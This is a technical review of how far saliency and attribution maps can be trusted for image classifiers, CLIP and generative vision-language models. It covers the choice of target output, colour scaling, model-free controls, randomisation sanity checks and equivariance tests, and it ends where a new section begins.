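# Reliability of saliency and attribution maps when images are edited or captions name absent objects

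## What a heatmap claims, and how it is made

An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, is a coloured overlay on an image. It scores how much each pixel or patch contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. Researchers first made these maps for image classifiers, which sort images into fixed categories, and later adapted them to models that handle images and text together. Developers use the maps to debug models and look for learned bias. Other people use them to help decide whether to rely on a prediction.

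In a typical case, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, gave the model CLIP a photograph of a dog with the caption "A dog is playing with frisbee". CLIP scores how well an image and a text match, and they computed a heatmap for that score. In the map from their own method, the bright regions correspond to the dog and the frisbee. A viewer will probably conclude that CLIP recognised both objects, connected each with its word, and based the score on them. The map supports at most the last of these conclusions, and whether it does depends on the method. Zhao and colleagues show maps from nine methods for the same photograph and caption, and the maps disagree. Some have noisy backgrounds, and some have bright points in places unrelated to the caption. The model was the same every time, so the disagreement comes from the methods.

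### The number that a map explains

An attribution map explains a single number, the target output. For a classifier, this is usually a class logit, the raw score for one category before the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities. For models that also take text, the choice of target is less obvious.

CLIP is an image-text encoder. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced it, describes training on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One network turns the image $I$ into a vector $F_I$, another turns the text $T$ into a vector $F_T$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

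$$S(I,T)=\frac{F_I\cdot F_T}{\lVert F_I\rVert\,\lVert F_T\rVert}$$

Training raises this score for matched pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes an objective in which a softmax compares the score of the right text with the scores of other texts, and a temperature parameter controls how sharp the comparison is. CLIP therefore learns to rank a matching text above other texts. The objective does not give the cosine for a single text a fixed meaning such as "present" or "absent".

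CLIP combines information from the image and the text only when it computes that cosine. Chen, Li and colleagues point out in *gScoreCAM* that CLIP has no cross-attention, which some other models use to exchange information between image and text during processing. In versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer, the image encoder cuts the picture into patches and represents each patch by a vector, or token. It also adds a class token, which collects information from the patches layer by layer. Only the class token from the last layer goes into the score.

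CLIP scores a text as a whole, so a CLIP map "for the word frisbee" is normally made from a separate prompt containing only that word. That prompt has its own text vector and score, so the map does not necessarily show what the word contributed within a longer sentence. Zhao and colleagues also compute scores for the individual words of a caption, and in their example "dog" and "frisbee" score highest.

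A generative vision-language model, such as LLaVA or Qwen-VL, writes text. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, and a language model processes them together with the user's question. The language model gives every possible next word (strictly, every word or piece of a word) a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The natural target output for the word $w_t$ is then

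$$S=\log p(w_t\mid x,\,q,\,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the image, $q$ the question and $w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}$ the words already written. Those earlier words matter a great deal. After "a dog is playing with a", some continuations are likely whatever the picture shows, and a map over the image has no place to display that part of the evidence.

Researchers were already using heatmaps to explain words before the present models existed. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) used the log-probability of a whole caption as the target. For a picture whose caption mentioned a pizza and a man, the map covered both but left out a nearby woman the caption did not mention. They also asked a question-answering model "What color is the firehydrant?" and mapped several possible answers. The map for "red" fell on the red lower part of the hydrant, the map for "yellow" on its yellow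 cap, and the map for "yellow and red" on the whole hydrant. Because one picture and one question gave three different maps, a map is hard to interpret without its target output.

### How the methods compute a map

In the formulas below, $x_i$ is a pixel or patch of the image $x$, $S$ is the target output, and $M_i$ is the map's score for $x_i$.

The simplest map is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned that a network behaves approximately like a linear function for images very close to the given one. The weights of that linear function are the derivatives of the score, so their size can rank the pixels:

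$$M_i=\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

For colour images they took the largest value across the colour channels. One backward pass through the network yields the whole map.

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input, which differs from how much that input contributes. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an investor who puts $x_1$ and $x_2$ into two investments and has $1.05x_1+10x_2$ after ten years. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment looks far more important. But if the investor put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first supplies 105,000 of the final capital and the second 10,000. Gradient times input, $M_i=x_i\,\partial S/\partial x_i$, gives these amounts.

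Both formulas fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The function climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing the output could depend on. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the actual image:

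$$M_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is $2\times\tfrac12=1$, the full change in the function. In general the scores add up to $S(x)-S(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The baseline represents the absence of evidence, and for images they suggest a black picture. With that baseline, the formula gives a score of zero to any pixel that is already black, however much the network relies on it.

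Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not each input's share. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the possible orders of adding the inputs, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. The output here depends on both inputs jointly, and no single list of scores fully expresses that.

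Grad-CAM works on a later layer of a convolutional network, where the network holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, that record where various patterns occur. For each feature map $A^k$, Selvaraju and colleagues average the gradient of the target output over the grid's $Z$ positions. They use the averages as weights:

$$\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big)$$

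The ReLU discards regions that lower the target's score. The resulting heatmap is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the classifier VGG-16, and software enlarges it to the size of the picture.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM on an adversarial image, a photograph of a cat and a dog with changes too slight for a person to notice. VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" about $10^{-16}$, yet the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat. They present this as evidence of robustness. It also means that a map can be sharp and well placed even when the model has almost ruled out the category, so the map needs to be shown with the model's score for that category.

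Other methods avoid gradients and disturb the picture instead. Occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image classifiers, covers one region $r$ at a time with a fill such as grey and records the fall in the output:

$$M_r=S(x)-S(x\text{ with }r\text{ covered})$$

Measuring the effect of covering part of an image is close to what most people take a heatmap to mean, but the result depends on the size of the covered region. When Ancona and colleagues varied the size of the grey square they used as a cover, the map concentrated on the main subject only with the larger squares. Networks are not linear, so the effect of hiding many pixels together is not the sum of the effects of hiding them separately.

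RISE, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hides many regions at once. It multiplies the picture by $N$ random masks $m^{(n)}$, runs the model on each masked picture, and averages the masks with the outputs as weights:

$$M_i\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m_i]}\sum_{n=1}^{N}S\big(x\odot m^{(n)}\big)\,m^{(n)}_i$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) explains that, ignoring the smoothing of the masks, the RISE score for pixel $i$ is the mean output over all masks that leave that pixel visible. A pixel with no influence therefore scores the overall average instead of zero, and only differences within the map carry information. RISE needs only the model's inputs and outputs, and Petsiuk and colleagues note that the output can be a captioning model's probability for the next word.

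Transformers offer a further source of maps, their attention weights. In each layer, every token takes in a weighted mixture of the other tokens' content, and the attention matrix holds the weights. A raw attention map takes the class token's weights in the last layer and lays them over the patches. By then, however, each patch token contains material from all over the picture, so a weight on a token is no longer a weight on what the picture shows at that spot. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which traces the mixing back to the input by multiplying the matrices of all $L$ layers:

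$$R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)},\qquad \hat A^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12\bar A^{(\ell)}+\tfrac12I$$

Here $\bar A^{(\ell)}$ is the attention in layer $\ell$ averaged over the layer's parallel attention units, called heads. The identity matrix $I$ accounts for the content each token carries forward unchanged.

The evidence for rollout comes from a six-layer text model trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. Each input word was blanked out in turn to measure its effect on the prediction. Over 2,000 sentences, the mean rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. The advantage nearly vanished on a pretrained sentiment model, where the correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Rollout also leaves out everything in the network except attention. *Interior interpretability with attention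 rollout* (2026) therefore interprets its results as propagation through attention only, not as the exact evolution of the network's internal states.

A more basic limitation is that neither formula includes the target output. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that, for a classifier, rollout gives the same map whichever category has the highest score. In CLIP, the image encoder never receives the text, so its raw attention and rollout maps are identical for "dog", "frisbee" and "submarine". *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a text-generating model by appending the target word to the prompt and collecting attention from that position. The method still did not use the model's output probabilities, and its maps showed large artefacts at the last two image patches.

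Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, bring the target back in. They multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the target output with respect to that weight, keep the positive products, and average over the heads $h$:

$$\bar A=\mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A\odot A)^+\big],\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$$

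$R$ starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it in turn. For models in which image and text attend to each other, Chefer and colleagues keep additional matrices for the interactions between the two. Zhao and colleagues found that the resulting maps for CLIP were sparse and confusing, because CLIP's attention concentrates on very few patches.

Image-text encoders also allow patch-text similarity maps, which compare the text with each patch separately: $M_i=\cos(F_i,F_T)$, where $F_i$ is the patch's vector and $F_T$ is the text's. In unmodified CLIP, background patches often match the text better than the object does. Methods such as MaskCLIP and CLIP Surgery produce more sensible maps by changing how patch information passes through the last layers. Zhao and colleagues object that the features in such a map are not necessarily the ones behind the final score. They were promoting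 a rival method, but the objection follows from CLIP's design, since the last layer's patch tokens never enter the score. A similarity map can therefore locate a frisbee well but poorly explain why the caption matched.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input were more relevant to a model's decision. Such a claim is faithful if it matches what the output depends on. It is plausible if it convinces people, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that this holds whether or not the model was right. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing a map with regions people have marked.

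An example from Petsiuk and colleagues shows how faithfulness and plausibility can differ. A classifier labels a photograph "car" because of the road. A faithful map would highlight the road, even though that looks like a mistake. A test that rewards maps for overlapping with a hand-drawn box around the car would give a higher score to a plausible but wrong map that highlights the car.

Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness altogether, because people who already knew what the model relied on would not need the map. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any summary of a large network loses information and a determined critic can always find a counterexample. Early figures for Grad-CAM suggest that the degree can be modest. On 2,510 photographs, its rank correlation with occlusion maps was 0.254, against 0.168 for guided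 backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method. On this measure Grad-CAM was the more faithful of the two, as Selvaraju and colleagues concluded, but 0.254 is weak agreement. In a separate comparison, on a question-answering model, Grad-CAM's correlation with maps of where people looked was only 0.136.

### Three faults that look alike on screen

If the heatmap for "frisbee" highlights the lawn, the lawn may have raised the score, perhaps because photographs of frisbees tend to show grass. In that case the map is correct and the model is relying on the wrong evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the model labelled several female doctors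 as nurses. When they retrained the model with more female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy on test images rose from 82% to 90%. The mislabelled doctors and the improvement after retraining are reasons to believe the maps.

It may also be that the frisbee raised the score and the method highlighted the wrong place. The levelled-off function above is the simplest example, because its gradient is zero for the only input that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues report that the same weakness causes gradient maps of real photographs to highlight irrelevant features. A developer who trusted such a map would try to fix a model that was working properly.

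Finally, the map may have little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a classifier's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down, and recomputed the maps at each stage. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even when the network no longer contained anything it had learned. Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell in between. A bird's outline remained visible after several stages, though the signs of the scores lost their correlation with the original almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model and still traces the object a person expects to see. The fault is especially easy to miss because the maps often look good.

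Passing the randomisation test rules out only that last fault. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on a new classifier design, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That inference goes too far, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong regions.

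### Changing the image or changing the text

The map alone does not show which fault is present, so one has to change something and run the model again. One can keep the caption fixed and edit the image, painting out only the lawn, then only the frisbee, and compare each score with the original. If the score falls without the lawn but hardly moves without the frisbee, the odd-looking map was right. However, Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an edited picture may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. They could find no empirical test that separated the effects of the edit from those of a misbehaving model and a misbehaving method, so they turned to axioms.

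One can also edit the text instead of the photograph, for example by replacing "frisbee" with "umbrella" in the caption when the picture contains no umbrella. CLIP still returns a cosine similarity, and a map for the new caption is as easy to compute as the old one. The test is whether the score drops and whether the highlight moves. Because the photograph is unchanged, unnatural pixels cannot explain the result, although an odd caption can also be unfamiliar to the model. For a model that generates text, the input also includes the words already written, and changing them can show how far they would have led to the next word without the picture. Some methods cannot respond to a change of text at all. A rollout map of CLIP's image encoder, for example, depends only on the photograph, so it stays the same whatever the caption.

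## Fixing what the map explains and what it must beat

Editing an image and rerunning the model tests a map only if the change is measured in the same output the map explains, so researchers need to choose that output before making any edit. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, compared heatmap methods on a detector of AI-generated photographs and made every method explain the detector's raw logit. If a method could not run on that target, they recorded it as invalid rather than switching it to another target.

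### Logit, probability or difference

For a classifier, one can explain the logit of a class, its probability after softmax, or the difference between the logits of two classes. The choice can change the map completely. Suppose a classifier receives a photograph of a dog on a sofa, and each logit splits exactly into contributions from three regions. The numbers are made up:

| Region | "Dog" logit | "Cat" logit | "Dog" minus "cat" |
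|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Dog's body | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Sofa | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The map for "dog" is brightest on the body. But the body raises the "cat" logit almost as much, perhaps because both animals have fur, so it does little to separate them. The map for "dog rather than cat" is brightest on the face, and the sofa's score becomes negative because the sofa raises the "cat" logit more than the "dog" logit. Both maps are correct, but the first explains the "dog" logit alone, while someone who wants to know why the model chose "dog" over "cat" needs the second, which explains the difference between the two logits.

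Some networks allow an exact split of this kind. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) starts from HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that multiplies each feature map by its gradient position by position instead of averaging the gradient first. If the network ends in a linear classifier without a bias term, the HiResCAM values add up to the logit, unlike Grad-CAM values. Subtracting one class's map from another's then splits the difference between their logits exactly. The split is over the cells of the last feature map, though, and each cell can contain information from a wide area of the picture.

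Setpal and Liu also show the problem with using one logit alone. Softmax ignores any amount added equally to all the logits. Adding 5 to the sofa's contribution in both the "dog" and "cat" columns of the table raises the logits to 12.0 and 9.5, but their difference is still 2.5 and, with only these two classes, the probability of "dog" is still 0.92. The sofa becomes the brightest region in the map for "dog", while the difference map does not change. Lerma and Lucas (2023) similarly argue in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that two training runs could produce models with the same probabilities around a given picture but very different logit gradients. They derive this mathematically and do not train such a pair, so it is unclear how often it happens.

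Using the probability as the target removes this freedom. If $z_i$ are the logits and $y_i$ the probabilities, the formula that Lerma and Lucas derive can be written as

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x}=y_c\Big(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}-\sum_i y_i\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}\Big)$$

The gradient of a class probability already compares that class with a weighted average of all the classes, as *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) points out. With two classes, it is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by $y(1-y)$, where $y$ is the class probability. This factor is 0.07 when $y$ is 0.92 and 0.0001 when $y$ is 0.9999, so the gradient almost disappears when the model is confident.

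For this reason, Lerma and Lucas suggest using logits for Grad-CAM and probabilities for integrated gradients, which is less affected because it collects gradients along a whole path. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) recommends almost the opposite, with probabilities for the Grad-CAM family and logits for gradient and integration methods. It also found that logit and probability maps differ less as the number of classes grows. There is no agreed default, so a map should be reported with its target.

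Lerma and Lucas also tried the logarithm of the probability $y_c$, and in their example the Grad-CAM maps looked almost the same as before. This is expected because the gradient of $\log y_c$ is the gradient of $y_c$ divided by $y_c$, which is a single number for any one picture. The choice did matter for a variant of Grad-CAM that combines gradients from a series of pictures, where $y_c$ varies.

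With more than two classes, the analyst must also choose what to compare against. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) subtracts the mean of the other logits, the largest of them, or their log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum. The log-sum-exp version equals the log-odds of the class, $\log\big(y_c/(1-y_c)\big)$, and its gradient does not fade merely because the model is confident. A specific rival class is easier to interpret, but "dog rather than cat" and "dog rather than wolf" may highlight different things. In *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026), which scores learned concepts instead of pixels, the sign of a score gives the direction in which a concept moves the difference between classes. A concept can score positive by raising one class, lowering the other, or doing both, as the dog's face does in the table, so it helps to show the two separate maps next to the difference.

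A classifier with only two categories often has a single logit, which Setpal and Liu note is already a comparison between them, so a detector like Kuturin and colleagues' needs no subtraction. For CLIP, one can subtract the image's cosine similarity to "a photo of a cat" from its similarity to "a photo of a dog". This difference is closer to the ranking that CLIP learned than either similarity alone. For a generative vision-language model, one can subtract the log-probabilities of two words at the same point in the text, which cancels the softmax denominator and leaves the difference between their logits.

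### How the colours are scaled

Software often stretches a map to its own minimum and maximum before colouring it:

$$\tilde M_i=\frac{M_i-\min M}{\max M-\min M}$$

If one map runs from 0 to 0.02 and another from 0 to 0.9, rescaling each to run from 0 to 1 makes them look equally vivid. Suppose these are occlusion maps for the logit of a two-category classifier that starts at a probability of 0.5. Covering the brightest region lowers the probability to 0.495 in the first case and to 0.29 in the second. The colours don't show whether a region hardly mattered or changed the decision.

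Stretching also moves the zero point. The values 3.0, 0.5 and −1.0 in the difference column become 1, 0.375 and 0, so the sofa, which favoured "cat", looks like neutral background. A colour scale with a neutral colour at zero and different colours on either side avoids this. Adebayo and colleagues scaled their maps to the range −1 to 1 and argued that the lost information would not affect how people perceive the pictures. That is reasonable for judging where a map is bright, but less so for judging whether the bright region mattered.

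Hiding weak values can also change a map's test results. Kuturin and colleagues made a display version of their preferred map, with a floor at the 80th percentile to suppress the background. They compared it with the unfloored map on 368 photographs in which an AI tool had edited one region. The floor raised the share of positive relevance inside the edited region from 0.278 to 0.476, but lowered average precision, which measures how well the map ranks edited pixels above the others, from 0.486 to 0.434.

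Sometimes a map has nothing to display. In the same audit, one Grad-CAM variant returned only zeros for 7 of 200 photographs, and RISE gave positive values on only 5 of the 200. Chefer and colleagues' method returned zeros for every photograph because the software did not supply the attention gradients it needs. If a map contains only tiny rounding errors, stretching its values for display can turn them into a colourful picture.

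A useful figure therefore has a colour bar with the raw values and their unit, and gives the model's output for the picture. Maps from the same method and target should share one scale. For methods with completeness, such as integrated gradients, the figure can also give the total $S(x)-S(x')$, so that readers can work out each region's share. Maps from different methods are harder to compare, because a gradient and a fall in a logit have different units. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) normalise maps by their second moment, which in practice means dividing by the root mean square of the values. This keeps zero in place and depends less on a single extreme pixel. But normalising each map separately also removes its overall strength, so it suits only comparisons of layout.

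### Controls made without the model

Even a properly scaled map must beat trivial controls, which are maps made without using the model. Kuturin and colleagues used uniform noise, a blurred blob in the centre, and the output of an edge detector. Because these maps don't depend on the model, their test scores cannot come from explaining it.

Noise alone is too weak a baseline for most photographs, because people tend to put the subject in the middle. Suppose the subject fills the central quarter of every picture, and a test measures how much of a map's brightest quarter lies on the subject. Noise scores about 25% and a well-shaped central blob close to 100%. A method with a score of 60% does more than twice as well as noise, but much worse than a blob that is the same for every picture. The pattern was similar in Kuturin and colleagues' audit, where average precision was 0.170 for noise, 0.380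 for edges and 0.462 for the blob. Occlusion scored 0.256, so it beat noise but not the other two baselines.

The central blob can also do well when the test covers the highlighted region, since covering the middle of a portrait hides the person. But it is not always the hardest control to beat. On 60 fully generated images, Kuturin and colleagues found that removing the centre changed the detector's output less than removing random regions did, probably because signs of generation are spread across the frame. It is safer to run all three controls and compare each method with whichever does best.

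To decide whether to accept a method, they subtract the control's score from the method's score on each picture, average the differences and compute a 95% interval by resampling. The method passes if the whole interval is above zero. They caution that passing shows only that the method beat a map that does not depend on the model, not that it is faithful, and that a method may fail because too few pictures were tested.

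### Scrambling the model

A method can also behave like an edge detector without anyone intending it. Adebayo and colleagues check for this with a randomisation test that scrambles a model in stages, from the output down. They used 17 stages on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. In a separate version, they scrambled one layer at a time and left the rest intact. They also tested small networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

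To compare the maps before and after, they calculated the rank correlation of the pixel scores, with and without their signs. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches by their means, variances and covariance, and the correlation between summaries of each map's edge directions.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies it by a Grad-CAM map. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results, preserving the outline but not the signs, because both formulas include the pixel values. Adebayo and colleagues showed that when random numbers replace the gradient, the product still looks like the picture, especially if the background is zero.

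Their other test scrambles the training labels. A network can memorise random labels for more than 95% of its training pictures and still do no better than chance on new ones. When a network was trained this way on handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a zero, and a viewer could easily have taken the map for a sensible explanation.

### Objections to the test

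These results led people to reject some methods and prefer others. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the images could explain the failures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight it, and a map for a random network may too. Similarity between the two maps therefore does not show that the method ignores the model. ImageNet photographs with a single object near the centre may have the same problem.

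They therefore designed tasks in which the maps for trained and random networks should differ. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one fixed group of categories, here the espresso. Guided backpropagation had failed earlier but passed this test, highlighting only the espresso for the trained network and both halves for a random one. The evidence is mainly example pictures, but these are more convincing than usual because the task determines which half matters. They show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, though its maps for trained and random networks may still look alike on an ordinary photograph of one object.

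Binder and colleagues found problems with both the measurement and the scrambling. In SSIM, the part that compares the variation within two patches $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and the similarity is very low. A method that drew fresh random noise every time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

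The scrambling is flawed because it starts at the output and leaves the lower layers trained. If those layers do not respond to a plain patch of lake, no later layer can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after scrambling. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. If two groups contain the same number of activations, and every value in one is at least ten times as large as any value in the other, Binder and colleagues' formula puts the chance that random weights let the weaker group contribute more to a neuron at no more than about 3%. Skip connections, which carry information around a layer, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits still correlated strongly with the originals. A faithful map should hardly change in that case, but that would lower its score on the test.

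They also compared scrambling with a test that blurs the highlighted regions. On the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images, guided backpropagation did substantially better in the blurring test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although it does worse than all of them under scrambling. They acknowledge that blurring is an imperfect test too, so this does not prove that guided backpropagation is the better method, but the two tests clearly measure different things. Binder and colleagues conclude that scrambling can show whether a map responds to the weights, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

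### Revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the test with two variants they had first proposed in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). The smooth version averages maps over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing them, and scrambles the network's layers starting from the input. Gradient methods did worse once averaging had removed their noise, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. The overall comparison changed little, with the largest gap in SSIM between methods falling from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

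The efficient version scrambles the whole network at once and does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in each map into bins, calculates the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and measures the relative increase:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat M)-\xi(M)}{\xi(M)}$$

Here $M$ is the original map and $\hat M$ the map after scrambling. The idea is that an explanation of a random network should be more disordered. This measure avoids SSIM, but a histogram does not record where the scores are. If scrambling moved a highlight from the dog to the sofa without changing any values, $q$ would be zero.

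Rankings changed a lot between the original and efficient tests, and guided backpropagation moved above the gradient methods. In some settings, pure noise ranked slightly above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture. Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests for reliability, with 1 as a perfect result. On VGG-16, across four groups of methods, the original test scored 0.52 to 0.65, and the other two improved on it modestly, with 0.53 to 0.69 for the smooth version and 0.55 to 0.65 for the efficient version. Every method they tried changed at least somewhat after scrambling, so all of them passed the yes-or-no version of the test.

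In more recent work, the results still depend heavily on which layers are scrambled. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), the rank correlation at layer 4 of a network was 0.02 when the scrambling proceeded from the output, −0.18 when it proceeded from the input, and 0.92 when that layer alone was scrambled. These figures are compatible, since scrambling a single layer does less damage, but reporting only one of them would give a very different impression. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambles just the last three layers of VGG-16 and uses the result only as a complementary diagnostic because of Binder and colleagues' objections.

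The choice of similarity measure can also reverse the verdict. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a test of the vision transformer of the same name, which has a built-in attribution map. After all the model's weights were scrambled, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure. But the rank correlation between patches had turned negative, and the most highlighted 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, when chance would give 0.10. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative values, because if every score is close to 1, two maps have a cosine close to 1 wherever their small peaks lie. RISE also had a near-perfect cosine in this experiment, which is consistent with its scores varying around a large average.

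A map's appearance is also a poor guide to whether it depends on the model's trained weights. The maps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) can resemble the output of an edge detector, but they do depend on the weights. On 100 ImageNet images, completely scrambling the weights reduced the maps' correlation with the originals to 0.278, and the regions above a threshold of 0.5 had an overlap of only 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1.

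The most defensible version of this check today is to scramble the whole network, keep the signs, and report both a rank correlation and the overlap of the brightest regions next to the value expected by chance. If the map barely changes, it should not be used to debug the model on that kind of picture. If it changes, the method has passed a check that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as necessary but not sufficient.

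Passing is weak evidence because any method that passes would still pass if we flipped all its maps from left to right. The rank correlation between the maps before and after scrambling would stay exactly the same. The flipped method would depend on the model as much as the original does, but it would highlight the wrong side of the picture.

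## Edits that leave the picture's content unchanged

Shifting the photograph would expose those mirrored maps. If every pixel moves ten places to the right, a useful map does too, but a mirrored one moves to the left. Flipping the photograph would not reveal them, because a mirrored map still flips when the picture does. More generally, an analyst can edit a picture without changing what it shows, confirm that the model's output is unchanged, and check what has happened to the map. The map should stay in place after faint noise or compression, and move with the picture after a shift, flip or rotation.

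### Invariance and equivariance

Let $g$ be the edit, $S$ the target output and $M(x)$ the map for image $x$. The model is invariant under $g$ if $S(gx)=S(x)$. A map is invariant if $M(gx)=M(x)$, and equivariant if

$$M(gx)=g\,M(x)$$

An attribution method is equivariant if editing the picture and then computing the map gives the same result as computing the map and then moving it in the same way. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, score equivariance by taking the cosine similarity of the two resulting maps and averaging it over a set of edits.

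Since cosine similarity can be misleading for smooth maps, two other measures are more informative. The rank correlation compares the order of all $n$ pixels. If $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s ranks in the two maps, and there are no ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ brightest pixels that two maps have in common, and it averages $k/n$ for unrelated maps of $n$ pixels. Some papers instead report intersection over union (IoU), which for regions of equal size is $o/(2-o)$, where $o$ is the overlap. An IoU of 0.5 therefore means the regions share two thirds of their area. If the edit moved the picture, the analyst has to move the second map back before comparing the two.

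If the model is exactly invariant, some methods are guaranteed to produce maps that move with the picture. A shift only rearranges pixels, so differentiating $S(gx)=S(x)$ gives $\nabla S(gx)=g\,\nabla S(x)$, which means the gradient map shifts too. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove similar guarantees for methods that use a baseline, if the edit leaves the baseline unchanged. A plain black image meets this condition, but a random one does not. They showed the problem with random baselines on a clothing classifier that is exactly invariant to shifts in which pixels leaving one side reappear on the other. The classifier gave a T-shirt the same probability before and after a shift, but Gradient SHAP, which uses random baselines, produced clearly different maps. The method must be at fault because, for this model, covering part of the shifted picture has the same effect as covering the same part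 of the original, so the evidence cannot have changed.

Most image models are only approximately invariant, so the guarantee doesn't hold for them. Crabbé and van der Schaar followed a network through training and found that its predictions stayed almost invariant to rotations and reflections while its gradients lost their equivariance. This can happen because a small change to a function can greatly change its gradient. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to an output changes the output by at most 0.01 but can change its gradient by as much as 10.

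### Adding a constant to every pixel

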